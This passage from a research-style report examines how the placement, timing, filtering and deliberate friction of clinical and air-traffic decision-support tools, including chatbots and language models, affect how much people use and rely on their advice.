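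The interviews are also weaker evidence against an effect of placement than they first appear, because most trainees were not choosing a chatbot over similar advice in the patient's record. Seven practices had no built-in AI, and in the others it mostly answered the telephone or helped manage the practice. Besides ChatGPT, the tools trainees used most were the AI features in Amboss, a medical reference service, followed by the AI summaries in Google's search results. Both appear where doctors already look things up, and the Google summaries require no extra step.

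Three trainees found ChatGPT faster or more helpful than AI tools made for medicine, while three others trusted the specialised tools more because those tools drew on selected sources. Researchers could test how much placement matters to these doctors by adding an equally good language model to the doctors' record system and seeing whether they still opened ChatGPT.

### Counting users or counting cases

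The gap in use between ignored built-in tools and popular separate ones is also smaller than it appears in published figures, because researchers count use in different ways.

| Tool | Where it is | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATIFY-CDS | In the health record | Cases in which clinicians used it | 3% |
| Heart-failure order set | In the health record | Cases in which clinicians used it | 10.4% |
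| iPDA | In the health record | Clinicians who used it within three months | Over 80% |
| Chatbots and other AI, German trainees | Mostly separate | Trainees who used AI at least several times a week | 15 of 17 |

The figure for the iPDA, a tool that shows patients their risk of conditions such as heart disease and stroke, comes from a survey described in *Systematic review to understand users perspectives on AI-enabled decision aids* (Hassan, Slight and colleagues, 2024). It seems to show that a built-in tool can be very popular, but most clinicians can use a tool and still use it in very few cases. Suppose 50 clinicians each see 20 suitable patients in three months. If 40 of them use the tool once each, 80% of clinicians have used it, but in only 4% of cases.

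A trainee who sees 30 patients a day and asks a chatbot about one of them is a daily user, but consults it in about 3% of cases. That figure counts every patient, while the 3% for STRATIFY-CDS counts only patients the tool was designed for. The trainee may have asked about the only puzzling patient of the day, and so used the chatbot almost every time it was likely to help.

The trainees' figures also include all uses of AI, such as writing letters and private use. The researchers tried to recruit people with varied experience of AI, but only 17 of the 48 they contacted took part. Those who rarely use AI may have been less interested. The study can therefore help explain why these volunteers open chatbots, but it can't show how many doctors do. A fair comparison of built-in and separate tools would record how often doctors felt unsure about a decision and how often they then consulted each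 kind of tool.

### Advice at the wrong moment

A doctor who opens a chatbot chooses when to ask, but the designer of a built-in tool has to predict when advice will be useful. This is difficult in emergency departments, where doctors do things in different orders. *Usability Testing of a Complex Clinical Decision Support Tool* found no single ideal point in the visit to show another built-in tool. The researchers chose two points, one earlier and one later, so that they could compare the effects.

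STRATIFY-CDS may also start too late, after some doctors have made up their minds. It can't identify suitable patients from their diagnosis, because doctors don't record it in time, so it starts only when someone orders a particular blood test or gives a diuretic into a vein. The model also needs test results that may be late or that nobody has ordered, so the researchers developed versions that can work with some of the data missing.

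Gaps in the record can make built-in advice less useful in other settings too. *Facing Dementia in Primary Care* (Yates, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian programme that added a dementia risk alert to general practitioners' record systems. Few took it up, partly because it did not work with all the software and partly because the records were incomplete. A doctor who suspects dementia can tell a chatbot that the patient repeated the same story twice, even if nobody has written this down. But typing takes time, and the doctor may leave out something important that is in the record.

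Well-timed advice also has to help with the decision. *Physicians' Perceptions of Clinical Decision Support to Treat Patients With Heart Failure* describes REVEAL-HF, a trial of an alert that showed doctors a patient's risk of dying within a year. The alert changed neither their decisions nor the patients' outcomes, and the trial's researchers thought this was because it made no specific recommendation. Some doctors at the Charité had a similar complaint about the kidney score. But a clear recommendation is not enough either, since STRATIFY-CDS gave one and still went largely unused.

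### What training can and cannot fix

Training was weak in several of these cases. Operators at three of the six nuclear plants considered theirs inadequate. Lapinsky and colleagues later met a main user of one display who thought a certain colour meant the system lacked data, when it meant a critical safety function was in jeopardy. Blomberg and colleagues wrote that they should have taught the dispatchers more about the alerts.

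More training could have taught the Danish dispatchers how to treat alerts that are usually wrong, though it would not have made the alerts more accurate. Dispatchers might have been more willing to act on alerts if they had known that the service accepted 28 unnecessary dispatches for each extra cardiac arrest found. Nobody has tested this, and it applies only if the service does accept that many.

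The staff who introduced STRATIFY-CDS promoted it through colleagues, meetings, flyers and emails. People who hear about a tool this way may have forgotten it by the time a suitable patient arrives. Penda's officers, by contrast, saw AI Consult's responses in every visit, so they had many chances to practise what their coaches taught them. That coaching may have helped to reduce the number of unresolved red alerts, but it would probably achieve less with a tool that a doctor needs once a month.

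Managers can undermine a tool as well as support it. At one nuclear plant, several senior managers told the inspectors that using the safety display was optional, whatever condition the plant was in. Operators there did not know who was supposed to monitor it, if anyone. Other plants had assigned the job to a supervisor, a reactor operator, or the shift technical advisor, a role created after Three Mile Island. Assigning the job gives at least one person a reason to check the display, although that person will still stop if the readings are wrong.

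### Who takes the blame?

A doctor may also reject good advice because following it exposes the doctor to blame. Suppose, with invented numbers, that STRATIFY-CDS recommends sending home 100 patients whom doctors would otherwise admit, and that two of them will have a serious complication wherever they are. If the doctors follow the advice, 98 patients avoid an unnecessary hospital stay and the hospital frees up beds. But the doctors may have to explain why two patients became seriously ill at home, whereas hardly anyone will blame them for 98 unnecessary stays if they admit everyone.

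*Barriers to and Facilitators of Technology Adoption in Emergency Departments* describes interviews with 20 emergency doctors in New York about tools for discussing options with patients who had fainted or had low-risk chest pain. The doctors named legal risk as one barrier to using the tools, along with doubts about their validity and a lack of time. These tools were for different conditions, but the doctors faced much the same choice between admitting a patient who is probably fine and sending that patient home. The interviews don't show how often fear of blame changed a decision.

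Doctors may be less deterred by the risk of blame when they use a private chatbot. Fourteen of the German trainees stressed that the decision remained theirs, and most used AI for ideas or to check a view they had already formed. If a doctor ignores a chatbot's suggestion, probably nobody else will know, but the hospital may have a log of her overriding a recommendation in the health record, which could look bad if the patient later dies. However, a doctor who enters a patient's details into a free application may break data protection rules, and seven trainees said that doctors need to know what they are allowed to enter.

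A hospital group could test whether fear of blame keeps doctors from using STRATIFY-CDS. It could keep the tool's button in the same place in all its emergency departments and, in a random half of them, promise to defend any doctor who sends a patient home in line with the tool's advice and good clinical practice. If use and discharges rose only in those departments, fear of blame was part of what had kept doctors from using the tool.

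## What are the costs of putting advice in the main view?

Advice on the main display is easier to see, but it can interrupt people's work and clutter the screen, making other information harder to find. If it appears too often, people may also stop reading it.

### What an interruption costs

An interruption lasts longer than the time it takes to read the alert. Suppose a doctor is working out a dose when a pop-up appears. She has to read it, check whether it is right, respond, and find her place in the calculation again. If reading takes 5 seconds, checking 15 and finding her place 10 (invented figures), the pop-up takes 30 seconds. She may also resume at the wrong step, and an alert log would not record that mistake.

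Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, points out that advice can create work even when the clinician agrees with it. When software flags a patient as likely to deteriorate, the clinician often has to look up the data behind the score, acknowledge the alert and record whether they agree, even if they had already reached the same conclusion. The article is an opinion piece that draws on other people's studies, and it doesn't measure how long this work takes.

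The harm an alert does also depends on what it interrupts. *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases* describes a coloured alert at the side of the anaesthetist's screen, designed at the University of California, San Francisco to reduce emissions from anaesthesia. The designers chose this placement because a pop-up might have appeared during a serious patient event. The anaesthetist would then have had to answer it before using the record again, even though advice about emissions can wait.

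Advice can also take up attention without requiring a response. The FAA's *Human-in-the-Loop Simulation Evaluating the Collocation of the User Request Evaluation Tool* (2005) describes an experiment in which 12 controllers worked in pairs with different combinations of three tools. One tool was a list on the radar display showing how much to delay each arriving aircraft. Observers rated controllers slightly less effective at prioritising tasks when they had the list. The observers said controllers paid so much attention to the list that they fell behind on other work, such as accepting aircraft from neighbouring sectors. The observers could see which tools were in use, so their expectations may have influenced these ratings.

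### Two tools that fitted separately but not together

The other two tools in the experiment, the conflict probe and a system for sending text messages to pilots, shared the associate's 21-inch screen. Each pair worked eight 45-minute sessions, one with each possible combination of the three tools, including none.

Associates had trouble finding information quickly when the probe and the message system were both running, although neither cluttered the display by itself. They had enlarged the probe's list of flights to cover most of the screen because a smaller window would have cut off some of the information. Clicking on the list brought it in front of the message windows and hid new information in them.

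The associates blamed the message windows for the clutter, and gave the probe low clutter ratings even when both tools were running. Sollenberger and Della Rocco, in *Human Factors Issues in the Collocation of URET, TMA, and CPDLC*, note that the associates already used the probe at work, but none had used the message system before. People may tend to blame the newest tool, so a manager who asks staff which tool to remove could get a misleading answer.

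It's unclear how much harm the clutter did. Associates tended to report more mental demand with two or three tools than with one, but never a high level, and both members of each pair rated their situation awareness highly. However, the researchers kept the traffic moderate to avoid overwhelming people who were new to some of the tools. They also designed the associate's message windows themselves, to represent what happens when separate teams develop tools without coordinating, so a finished product might have caused less trouble.

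Some controllers also wanted the arrival delays on the associate's display, but worried that another list would add to the clutter. They suggested putting each delay in the probe's existing list of flights.

### More tools on a larger screen

The FAA later tested a workstation with much more on it. In *Optimization of Air Traffic Control Information Presentation*, Zingale, Woroch and colleagues (2021) gave 16 controllers a 43-inch radar display with the conflict probe, text messages to pilots, suggested reroutes, suggestions for delaying arrivals, and electronic requests between controllers.

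The probe's alerts appeared in the aircraft labels and in a list on the radar display, but eight of the 16 controllers never clicked on them there. Controllers at the radar position used the probe in only 26 of 128 sessions. Some complained that the lines showing conflicting routes cluttered the display and stayed until someone clicked to remove them. So putting a tool on the main display doesn't guarantee that controllers will use it much. But every session included the other new tools, so we can't tell whether crowding caused the low use. As in the earlier simulation, counting clicks also misses any alerts that controllers read without opening.

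Controllers with long experience gave the probe a median clutter rating of 7 out of 10, compared with 3.5 among those with five years or less. This difference was not statistically significant, but the experienced group found the probe's symbols significantly harder to understand. Additions to a display may hinder people more when they have spent decades learning where to look on it.

Poorly chosen symbols can be misread or missed even when there is plenty of room. The letter "C" in an aircraft's label meant that the software suggested a speed change, but controllers could mistake it for "CA", the conflict warning. A request from another controller appeared as a small green triangle, which some found hard to notice. In one session, a controller did not respond to such a request, and the aircraft it concerned came too close to another. He was surprised to learn that he had been responsible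 for it. He may not have seen the triangle, although the report doesn't establish this.

The larger screen gave controllers more freedom to arrange their menus, but some found that things were too far away. Enlarging a display can therefore reduce clutter but make each item harder to reach. Some controllers also described "tunnel vision" while working through the menus for requests, which disrupted their radar scanning.

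Zingale and colleagues measured the controllers' pupils, which widen with mental effort, as a more objective sign of overload. Pupils were larger in heavier traffic, but not when controllers looked at labels with more information. This is weak evidence that fuller labels do little harm, because pupil size also reflects whatever else the controller is thinking about.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

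Suppose software checks 10,000 patients for a condition that 1% of them have. It flags 90% of those with the condition (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

patients with the condition = 10,000 × 0.01 = 100

true alerts = 100 × 0.9 = 90

false alerts = 9,900 × 0.1 = 990

share of alerts that are true = 90 / (90 + 990) = 8.3%

The software classifies 90% of patients correctly, but 11 of every 12 alerts are false because patients without the condition outnumber those with it 99 to 1. The error rate is the same in both groups.

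| Patients with the condition | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts per 10,000 patients | True alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 1,080 | 90 | 8% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 1,089 | 99 | 9% |
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 189 | 90 | 48% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 1,800 | 900 | 50% |

Catching nearly every case barely changes the share of alerts that are true. That share rises to almost half if the software wrongly flags 1% of patients without the condition instead of 10%, or if it is used in a clinic where the condition is ten times as common. Alerts that work well in a specialist clinic may therefore be mostly wrong in general practice, even if the model performs equally well in both.

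If each alert takes 30 seconds, the 1,080 alerts in the first row take nine hours, or six minutes for each true alert. Six minutes is little time to spend for an early warning of a deadly condition, but the doctor, like the dispatchers in Copenhagen, finds that most of the alerts are wrong.

The problem grows with the number of tools. Modi describes hospitals where AI tools from different vendors run side by side and produce overlapping alerts. If five tools each have a specificity of 90% and make their errors independently, a patient with none of the five conditions has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of triggering at least one alert. False alerts accumulate in the same way when a single language model checks a record for dozens of possible mistakes.

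### When do ignored alerts mean fatigue?

Doctors have alert fatigue when earlier alerts have made them less likely to pay attention to the next one, even if it is correct. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* traces the idea to studies of aviation and nuclear power, where operators faced frequent false alarms. The number of overrides is an unclear sign of fatigue because it can include false alerts that doctors read and rightly rejected. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a clearer sign, in an intensive care unit where staff overrode some warnings about duplicate orders without reading them.

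More accurate alerts may not solve the problem if there are more of them. Modi cites research in which clinicians who received more frequent alerts reported a higher workload and more emotional exhaustion, even though the alerts had become more accurate. This is only an association, and a ward with many very sick patients would probably have both more alerts and more exhausted staff.

Hospitals often track the override rate, the share of alerts that staff dismiss without following, and it varies widely. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025), a pop-up recommended assessing a patient's suicide risk, and clinicians did not choose to do so in 168 of 289 visits (58%). In the Nairobi trial of AI Consult, officers did not follow 23% of the red alerts at all. Doctors in another hospital system overrode only 3% of duplicate-test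 alerts when they had to telephone the laboratory to order the test.

These figures don't show which staff were most fatigued. In the worked example, a doctor with perfect judgment would override 92% of the alerts. In Nairobi, where experts thought most of the advice was sound, 23% is more worrying. The 3% may mean that few duplicate tests were necessary, or that doctors gave up on some necessary ones to avoid the call. The hospital system avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, but that figure excludes the doctors' time on the telephone.

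To detect fatigue, a hospital could have experts judge a sample of alerts, as the Nairobi researchers did, and track how often staff follow the correct ones. If that share falls month by month while the alerts stay equally good, staff are probably paying less attention.

### A pop-up against a quiet icon

Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019), in *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, suggest that advice may cause less fatigue if it doesn't interrupt. But people may also overlook it. Walsh and colleagues compared interruptive and noninterruptive advice in Vanderbilt University Medical Center neurology clinics that did not routinely screen every patient for suicide risk.

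When a patient checked in, software estimated the probability that the patient would attempt suicide within 30 days. If the probability was 2% or more, as it was in 596 of 7,732 visits, the software randomly chose how to present the advice. In one group, a pop-up window appeared and an icon stayed in the panel that summarises the patient's record. In the other, only the icon appeared, with the words "elevated suicide risk score", and clinicians could hover over it to open the same window.

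| | Pop-up and icon | Icon only |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The pop-up got more clinicians to act, but 58 of the 121 decisions to assess a patient in the pop-up group led to no documented assessment, compared with one of the 12 in the icon group. Some clinicians may have asked the questions without recording the answers, and others may have clicked "yes" just to close the window. Counting clicks therefore exaggerates the pop-up's effect, though the pop-up still led to almost six times as many documented assessments as the icon.

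The icon may have had no effect. A year earlier, when clinicians had neither version, they documented an assessment in 8% of visits by patients at similar risk. However, the trial's figures seem to include only assessments by clinicians who first clicked to choose one, so they may miss some assessments in the icon group.

The trial can't show whether the pop-up prevented suicide attempts, because neither group had any recorded attempts. The patients' average predicted risk was about 3.3%, so about 19 of the 561 would be expected to attempt suicide within 30 days. Either the software greatly overestimated the risk in these clinics, or the hospital's records missed attempts.

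The trial reported no safety problems, but it was a poor test of the harm that pop-ups do. The 71 clinicians saw an average of about four pop-ups each in six months, which is hardly enough to cause fatigue. The trial also did not measure how much time the alert took from the neurological problem the patient had come about.

### Can alerts harm patients?

Trials of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, had a better chance of detecting harm. They compared alerts with usual care rather than with a quiet display, so they don't isolate the effect of interrupting doctors. The review *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes the first randomized trial, in which doctors received alerts for 1,201 patients and another 1,192 patients had usual care. After seven days, the two groups did not differ in a combined measure of kidney function, dialysis and death.

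*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* notes that, in one trial, surgical patients had more dialysis if their doctors received alerts. In a trial published in 2021, alerts were associated with more deaths in non-teaching hospitals. Both results come from subgroups, and researchers who examine enough subgroups will find some differences by chance. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients. They found no reduction in deaths with alerts, but fewer patients' kidney injuries got worse. Doctors also used more dialysis and consulted kidney specialists more often.

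More dialysis could mean that doctors treated patients in time, or that an alarming message led them to treat patients who would have recovered anyway. Since deaths did not fall, some of the treatment may have been unnecessary, so an alert could do harm even when doctors pay full attention to it.

### Which alerts should interrupt?

Designers can reserve interruptions for the most serious alerts. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* recommends matching the degree of interruption to both how critical the problem is and what the clinician is doing. The study also suggests why hospitals don't always follow this rule. Administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to safety incidents, so an alert could meet their standard even if everyone dismissed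 it. The staff who received the alerts wanted them to change treatment and improve outcomes.

Penda's green, yellow and red responses are an example of such tiers, but the trials compared AI Consult with no visible tool, not with a version that displayed all advice the same way. The main risk is that staff will ignore the less prominent tiers. Staff rarely responded to the icon at Vanderbilt, and the visible but non-interruptive alert in Copenhagen made no clear difference to how often dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest. Tiers are probably most useful for advice that staff can safely miss.

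Another remedy is to show the alert only when someone can act on it. Blecker and colleagues built a pop-up that recommends a heart-failure drug while a doctor is entering orders, so the doctor can add the drug immediately. Facebook's experience moving bug reports into code review suggests that timing can matter a great deal, although other things changed at the same time.

Advice can appear in the wrong place as well as at the wrong time. In the 2021 simulation, controllers rejected the arrival tool's suggestions in 70% of their interactions with it. They explained that their sector was too small for the delays it proposed, and some of its suggested routes went through restricted airspace. Switching the tool off in such sectors would remove many useless suggestions without losing good ones.

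Hospitals can also restrict alerts to the patients they are most likely to help, who aren't necessarily those at highest risk. A later analysis of the first kidney trial used uplift modelling, which estimates how much difference an alert makes to each kind of patient. Patients whose kidney injury developed slowly, including older patients and women, seemed most likely to benefit. Doctors may notice a sudden decline without help but miss a gradual one. Researchers still need to test this in a new trial, because an analysis that searches for the patients who did best with alerts will find some even if the alerts do nothing.

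### Does filtering hide near misses?

Filtering alerts by urgency or risk reduces their number but usually hides some true ones. Suppose the hospital in the first example raises its threshold, so that specificity rises to 99% and sensitivity falls to 60%. The software now produces 60 true alerts and 99 false ones, instead of 90 and 990. If fatigued doctors acted on 20% of the true alerts before, they helped 18 patients. They will help more than 18 under the new threshold if they act on more than 30% of the 60 true alerts.

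It is uncertain whether filtering increases attention that much. When their display showed only imminent conflicts, radar controllers in the earlier air traffic experiment opened a larger share of the alerts but fewer in total.

Staff may also object if a filter hides cases that almost triggered an alert. Two aircraft predicted to pass 6 miles apart won't break the 5-mile rule, but a small turn could bring them too close. A patient just below a risk threshold is almost as likely to fall ill as one just above it. If the filter hides almost everything, staff may wonder whether the software is still running, although a small signal like Penda's green tick can reassure them.

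Filtering by time delays an alert rather than deleting it. A conflict that the probe predicts 20 minutes ahead will still appear at six minutes if nobody has resolved it by then, so the controller loses up to 14 minutes of planning time. Designers can also keep the hidden alerts in a separate list, as long as someone is assigned to check it.

In the hospital example, the higher threshold hides 921 alerts, of which 30 are true. At 30 seconds each, a nurse could review them all in just under eight hours, or about 15 minutes for each patient found. That may well be worth the nurse's time, even if it isn't worth interrupting doctors 921 times.

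## Can deliberate friction make people rely on advice more accurately?

Friction usually makes people use advice less, but some designers add it on purpose, hoping the effort will make people think for themselves before accepting the software's suggestions. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt doctors before they act on a first impression. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions.

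Designers can make people decide before they see the advice, make them wait or ask for it, or make them confirm a choice, such as opening the advice. People who decide first can compare their own answer with the advice. A wait gives people time to form their own answer, though they may use that time for something else. If people have to ask for advice, those who already know the answer can skip it. A confirmation step gives people a chance to change their minds.

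### Swapping ingredients

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied this approach to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online workers. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

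Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation of how much carbohydrate each swap would cut. In the three designs with friction, participants had to click to see the suggestion, give their own answer before seeing it and then revise that answer, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
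| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's ingredient when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Friction reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but people with no AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The three friction designs did not differ significantly, so we can't tell from this experiment which form works best.

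Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. On a five-point scale, participants rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.6 with friction and 3.8 without, and their trust in it at 3.7 with friction and 3.9 without. Neither difference was significant, although participants did find the friction designs more complex. The claim rests mainly on correlations, in which people who liked or trusted a system more did worse when the AI was wrong. These correlations may arise because people who trust a system check its advice less, whatever the design.

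### Less use or better judgment?

Over-reliance would also fall if friction merely made people less willing to follow any advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) use signal detection theory to measure separately how well people distinguish correct advice from wrong advice and how readily they follow advice in general. They include only cases where the advice conflicts with the person's own judgment. The hit rate (HR) is the share of correct advice that people follow in those cases, and the false alarm rate (FAR) is the share of wrong advice they follow.

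d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ × [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. Discrimination (d′) is 0 if people follow good and bad advice equally often. General reluctance (c) is positive if people tend to reject advice and negative if they tend to accept it.

In the first section's worked example, good advice could correct 50 errors and bad advice could spoil 30 correct decisions. Suppose clinicians open all the advice, and a designer tries two kinds of friction, each of which halves over-reliance.

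| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | d′ | c | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No friction | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| Friction that lowers all use | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Friction that improves discrimination | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 40 | 6 | 34 |

Both kinds of friction would look equally effective in a study that measured only over-reliance, even though one leaves the clinic worse off than no friction. Reducing all use of the advice would help only if bad advice could cause more than 50 wrong decisions.

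Researchers should count only cases where a person's own answer conflicts with the AI's advice. Counting all agreement would make someone who ignored the AI completely seem good at judging its advice. That person would still agree with the AI more often when it was right, because both would often reach the same correct answer.

Researchers therefore need to know what people would have decided alone. But asking everyone to answer before seeing the AI's advice is itself a form of friction, which leaves no friction-free group for comparison. One solution is to have a separate group work on the same cases without AI, as Buçinca and colleagues did.

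They don't report d′, but their no-AI group allows a rough check. Suppose friction only made people ignore the AI on some meals and answer those as the no-AI group did. To raise their accuracy from 8% to 27% when the AI was wrong, they would have to ignore it on 46% of meals, since (27 − 8) / (49 − 8) = 0.46. Their overall accuracy would then fall from 56% to about 50%, because people do worse on average without the AI. It was actually 57%, so friction seems to have made people better at telling good advice from bad, although each of these averages has a margin of error of several percentage points.

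### When people already reject good advice

Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, including dermatologists judging skin lesions and doctors judging growths in colonoscopy videos. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected its answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

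These rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and very reluctant to change their minds. The AI correctly disagreed with them in 21% of all cases and wrongly disagreed in 13%, so for every 100 decisions, advice corrected about 7 errors and introduced between 2 and 3. If friction had halved the use of right and wrong advice alike, it would have halved the net gain.

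Friction that lowers use would probably be just as unhelpful in the Nairobi clinics, where officers did not follow much of the sound advice. It is better suited to settings like the meal experiment, where people gave up correct answers too easily.

Deciding first may even contribute to the reluctance. In several of Berger's datasets, people gave an answer before they saw the advice. Committing to an answer may have led them to defend it even when it was wrong. The pooled figures can't show whether this happened, because the datasets also differed in tasks and participants.

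Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI decide separately, with a second person breaking the tie if they disagree, so that the first person never has to judge the advice. When the researchers simulated this by combining existing answers, it was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. In disagreements, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when the AI was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. The method did better than ordinary advice because it used more of the AI's correct answers, which outweighed accepting more of its wrong ones.

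It also needs a second person in 22–49% of cases, which many clinics could not afford. These second people had judged every case without knowing whether a colleague and the AI disagreed. In a real hospital, someone who knows about the disagreement may decide differently.

### An extra click before a language model's answer

*Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested a confirmation step with 100 online participants, who answered multiple-choice questions on four topics and could click a button to see a language model's answer. For 53 of them, the software used selective friction, adding effort only in some cases. If a participant had beaten the model's average score on a topic in a short quiz, a second button appeared, with a message that asked whether they really wanted to see the model's answer and gave the model's average score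 and their own estimated score.

The researchers deliberately worsened the model's answers in foreign policy and computer science so that its accuracy would vary between topics.

| Topic | Model's accuracy | Participants who got the second button | Accuracy without selective friction | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US foreign policy | 30% | 42 of 53 | 40% | 46% |
| Elementary mathematics | About 30% | 49 of 53 | 67% | 66% |
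| Computer science | 60% | 12 of 53 | 55% | 58% |
| Biology | About 90% | None | 67% | 67% |

The friction group opened the model's answers significantly less often in all four topics, including biology, where nobody got the second button and the model could have helped most. Messages about the model's poor mathematics may have convinced people that it was poor at everything. Afterwards, the friction group guessed on average that it would get 55% of biology questions right, and the other group guessed 60%. Both guesses were far too low.

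None of the changes in accuracy was significant. Use fell on both good and bad topics, which looks more like general reluctance than better discrimination, but nobody can calculate d′ because participants gave only a final answer. Some participants also said they had clicked out of curiosity or to confirm an answer they already had, so fewer clicks don't necessarily mean less reliance.

The quiz had only five questions per topic, so it could easily misjudge people. Someone who knows the answer to 30% of mathematics questions, no more than the model does, has a 47% chance of getting at least two out of five right. The software would then tell them they were better than the model.

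The second button also came with new information, so we can't tell whether people reacted to the extra effort or to the scores. Collins and colleagues could separate the two effects by giving some participants only the scores and others only the extra click. If the scores alone had the same effect, a designer could inform people about the model's weaknesses without making its answers harder to reach.

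### Requested and unavoidable advice

Having to ask for advice is a weak barrier if people nearly always ask. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants saw six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong.

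In most of the experiments, participants could click to see the model's answer, but in the last one it appeared automatically. Some participants also gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. The table compares the last two experiments, which were otherwise the same.

| | "I don't know", no money at stake | Correct, no money at stake | "I don't know", money at stake | Correct, money at stake |
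|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, first experiment | 32% | 28% | 41% | 27% |
| Advice on request | 2% | 11% | 8% | 16% |
| No AI, second experiment | 35% | 27% | 39% | 27% |
| Unavoidable advice | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

Both kinds of advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers and greatly reduced accuracy. People were two to four points more accurate when they had to ask for advice, but this difference may be due to chance because it comes from comparing two separate experiments. Having to click for advice can't have protected them much, because without money at stake they asked for an average of 5.3 of the six answers.

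Putting money at stake had a clearer effect than making people click for advice. With money at stake, people asked for 4.5 answers on average, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. But at those rates, a participant with advice on request would still lose about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for someone with no AI.

Misplaced confidence may be part of the problem. In an earlier experiment in the series, people without AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100, and those who could ask for advice rated theirs at 76. A doctor who feels unsure can order a test or ask a colleague, but may do neither if a chatbot's answer removes the doubt.

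Because the advice was nearly always wrong, these experiments can't show whether asking or money helps people tell good advice from bad. A participant who refused all advice would have done well without judging any of it. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that people might respond differently to advice that is usually right.

### Do reflective questions help?

Designers can also ask people to reflect after they have seen the advice. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six interface mechanisms in decisions about meals for people with diabetes. Each of 108 participants answered 20 questions, first alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with one of these mechanisms:

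- a text explanation
- a visual explanation
- the AI's confidence level
- a request to enter their own confidence and estimate the AI's
- reflective questions written by the AI
- a chart comparing their past performance with the AI's

Participants first answered alone, so the published counts can be used to test whether they could tell good advice from bad. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they corrected their answer in 200 of 481 cases (42%). When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they gave up the correct answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). They therefore followed bad advice about as readily as good (d′ ≈ −0.1). Their accuracy rose from 65% to 68%, but always following the AI would have given them 78%.

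These counts combine all six groups, so they can't show whether any mechanism helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Accuracy improved significantly among people who saw the AI's confidence level, but not among those who had to enter confidence ratings or answer reflective questions. Each group had only 18 people, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Chen and colleagues also label some results inconsistently. Their text reports a significant drop in trust after the reflective questions, but their table lists the same result under the performance chart.

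Reflective questions may be more useful for longer output, where people can overlook more. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 online participants reviewed a language model's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One group took a quiz about the plan's assumptions, and another chose the plan's most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

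People who took only the assumptions quiz had the lowest rates of both over-reliance and under-reliance, as they would if the quiz helped them tell good advice from bad. But neither rate differed significantly from that of people who were asked no questions, and their over-reliance was significantly lower only in comparison with the "what if" group. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the quiz was associated with lower odds of an accurate verdict than no questions. The study therefore doesn't establish that the quiz is better than asking no questions.

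Other recent results are also mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 participants in which three kinds of forced reflection did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites a study in which people judged information better when the software phrased its assessment as a question than when it gave an explanation.

### Time pressure and repeated confirmation

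A 30-second wait matters little in an online experiment, but a doctor who sees 40 patients a day would lose 20 minutes. In Copenhagen, the same wait would have cancelled the alerts' 20-second head start over the dispatchers. Air traffic controllers may have time to make their own decision first when a probe predicts a conflict 20 minutes ahead, but not when a warning comes two minutes before the conflict.

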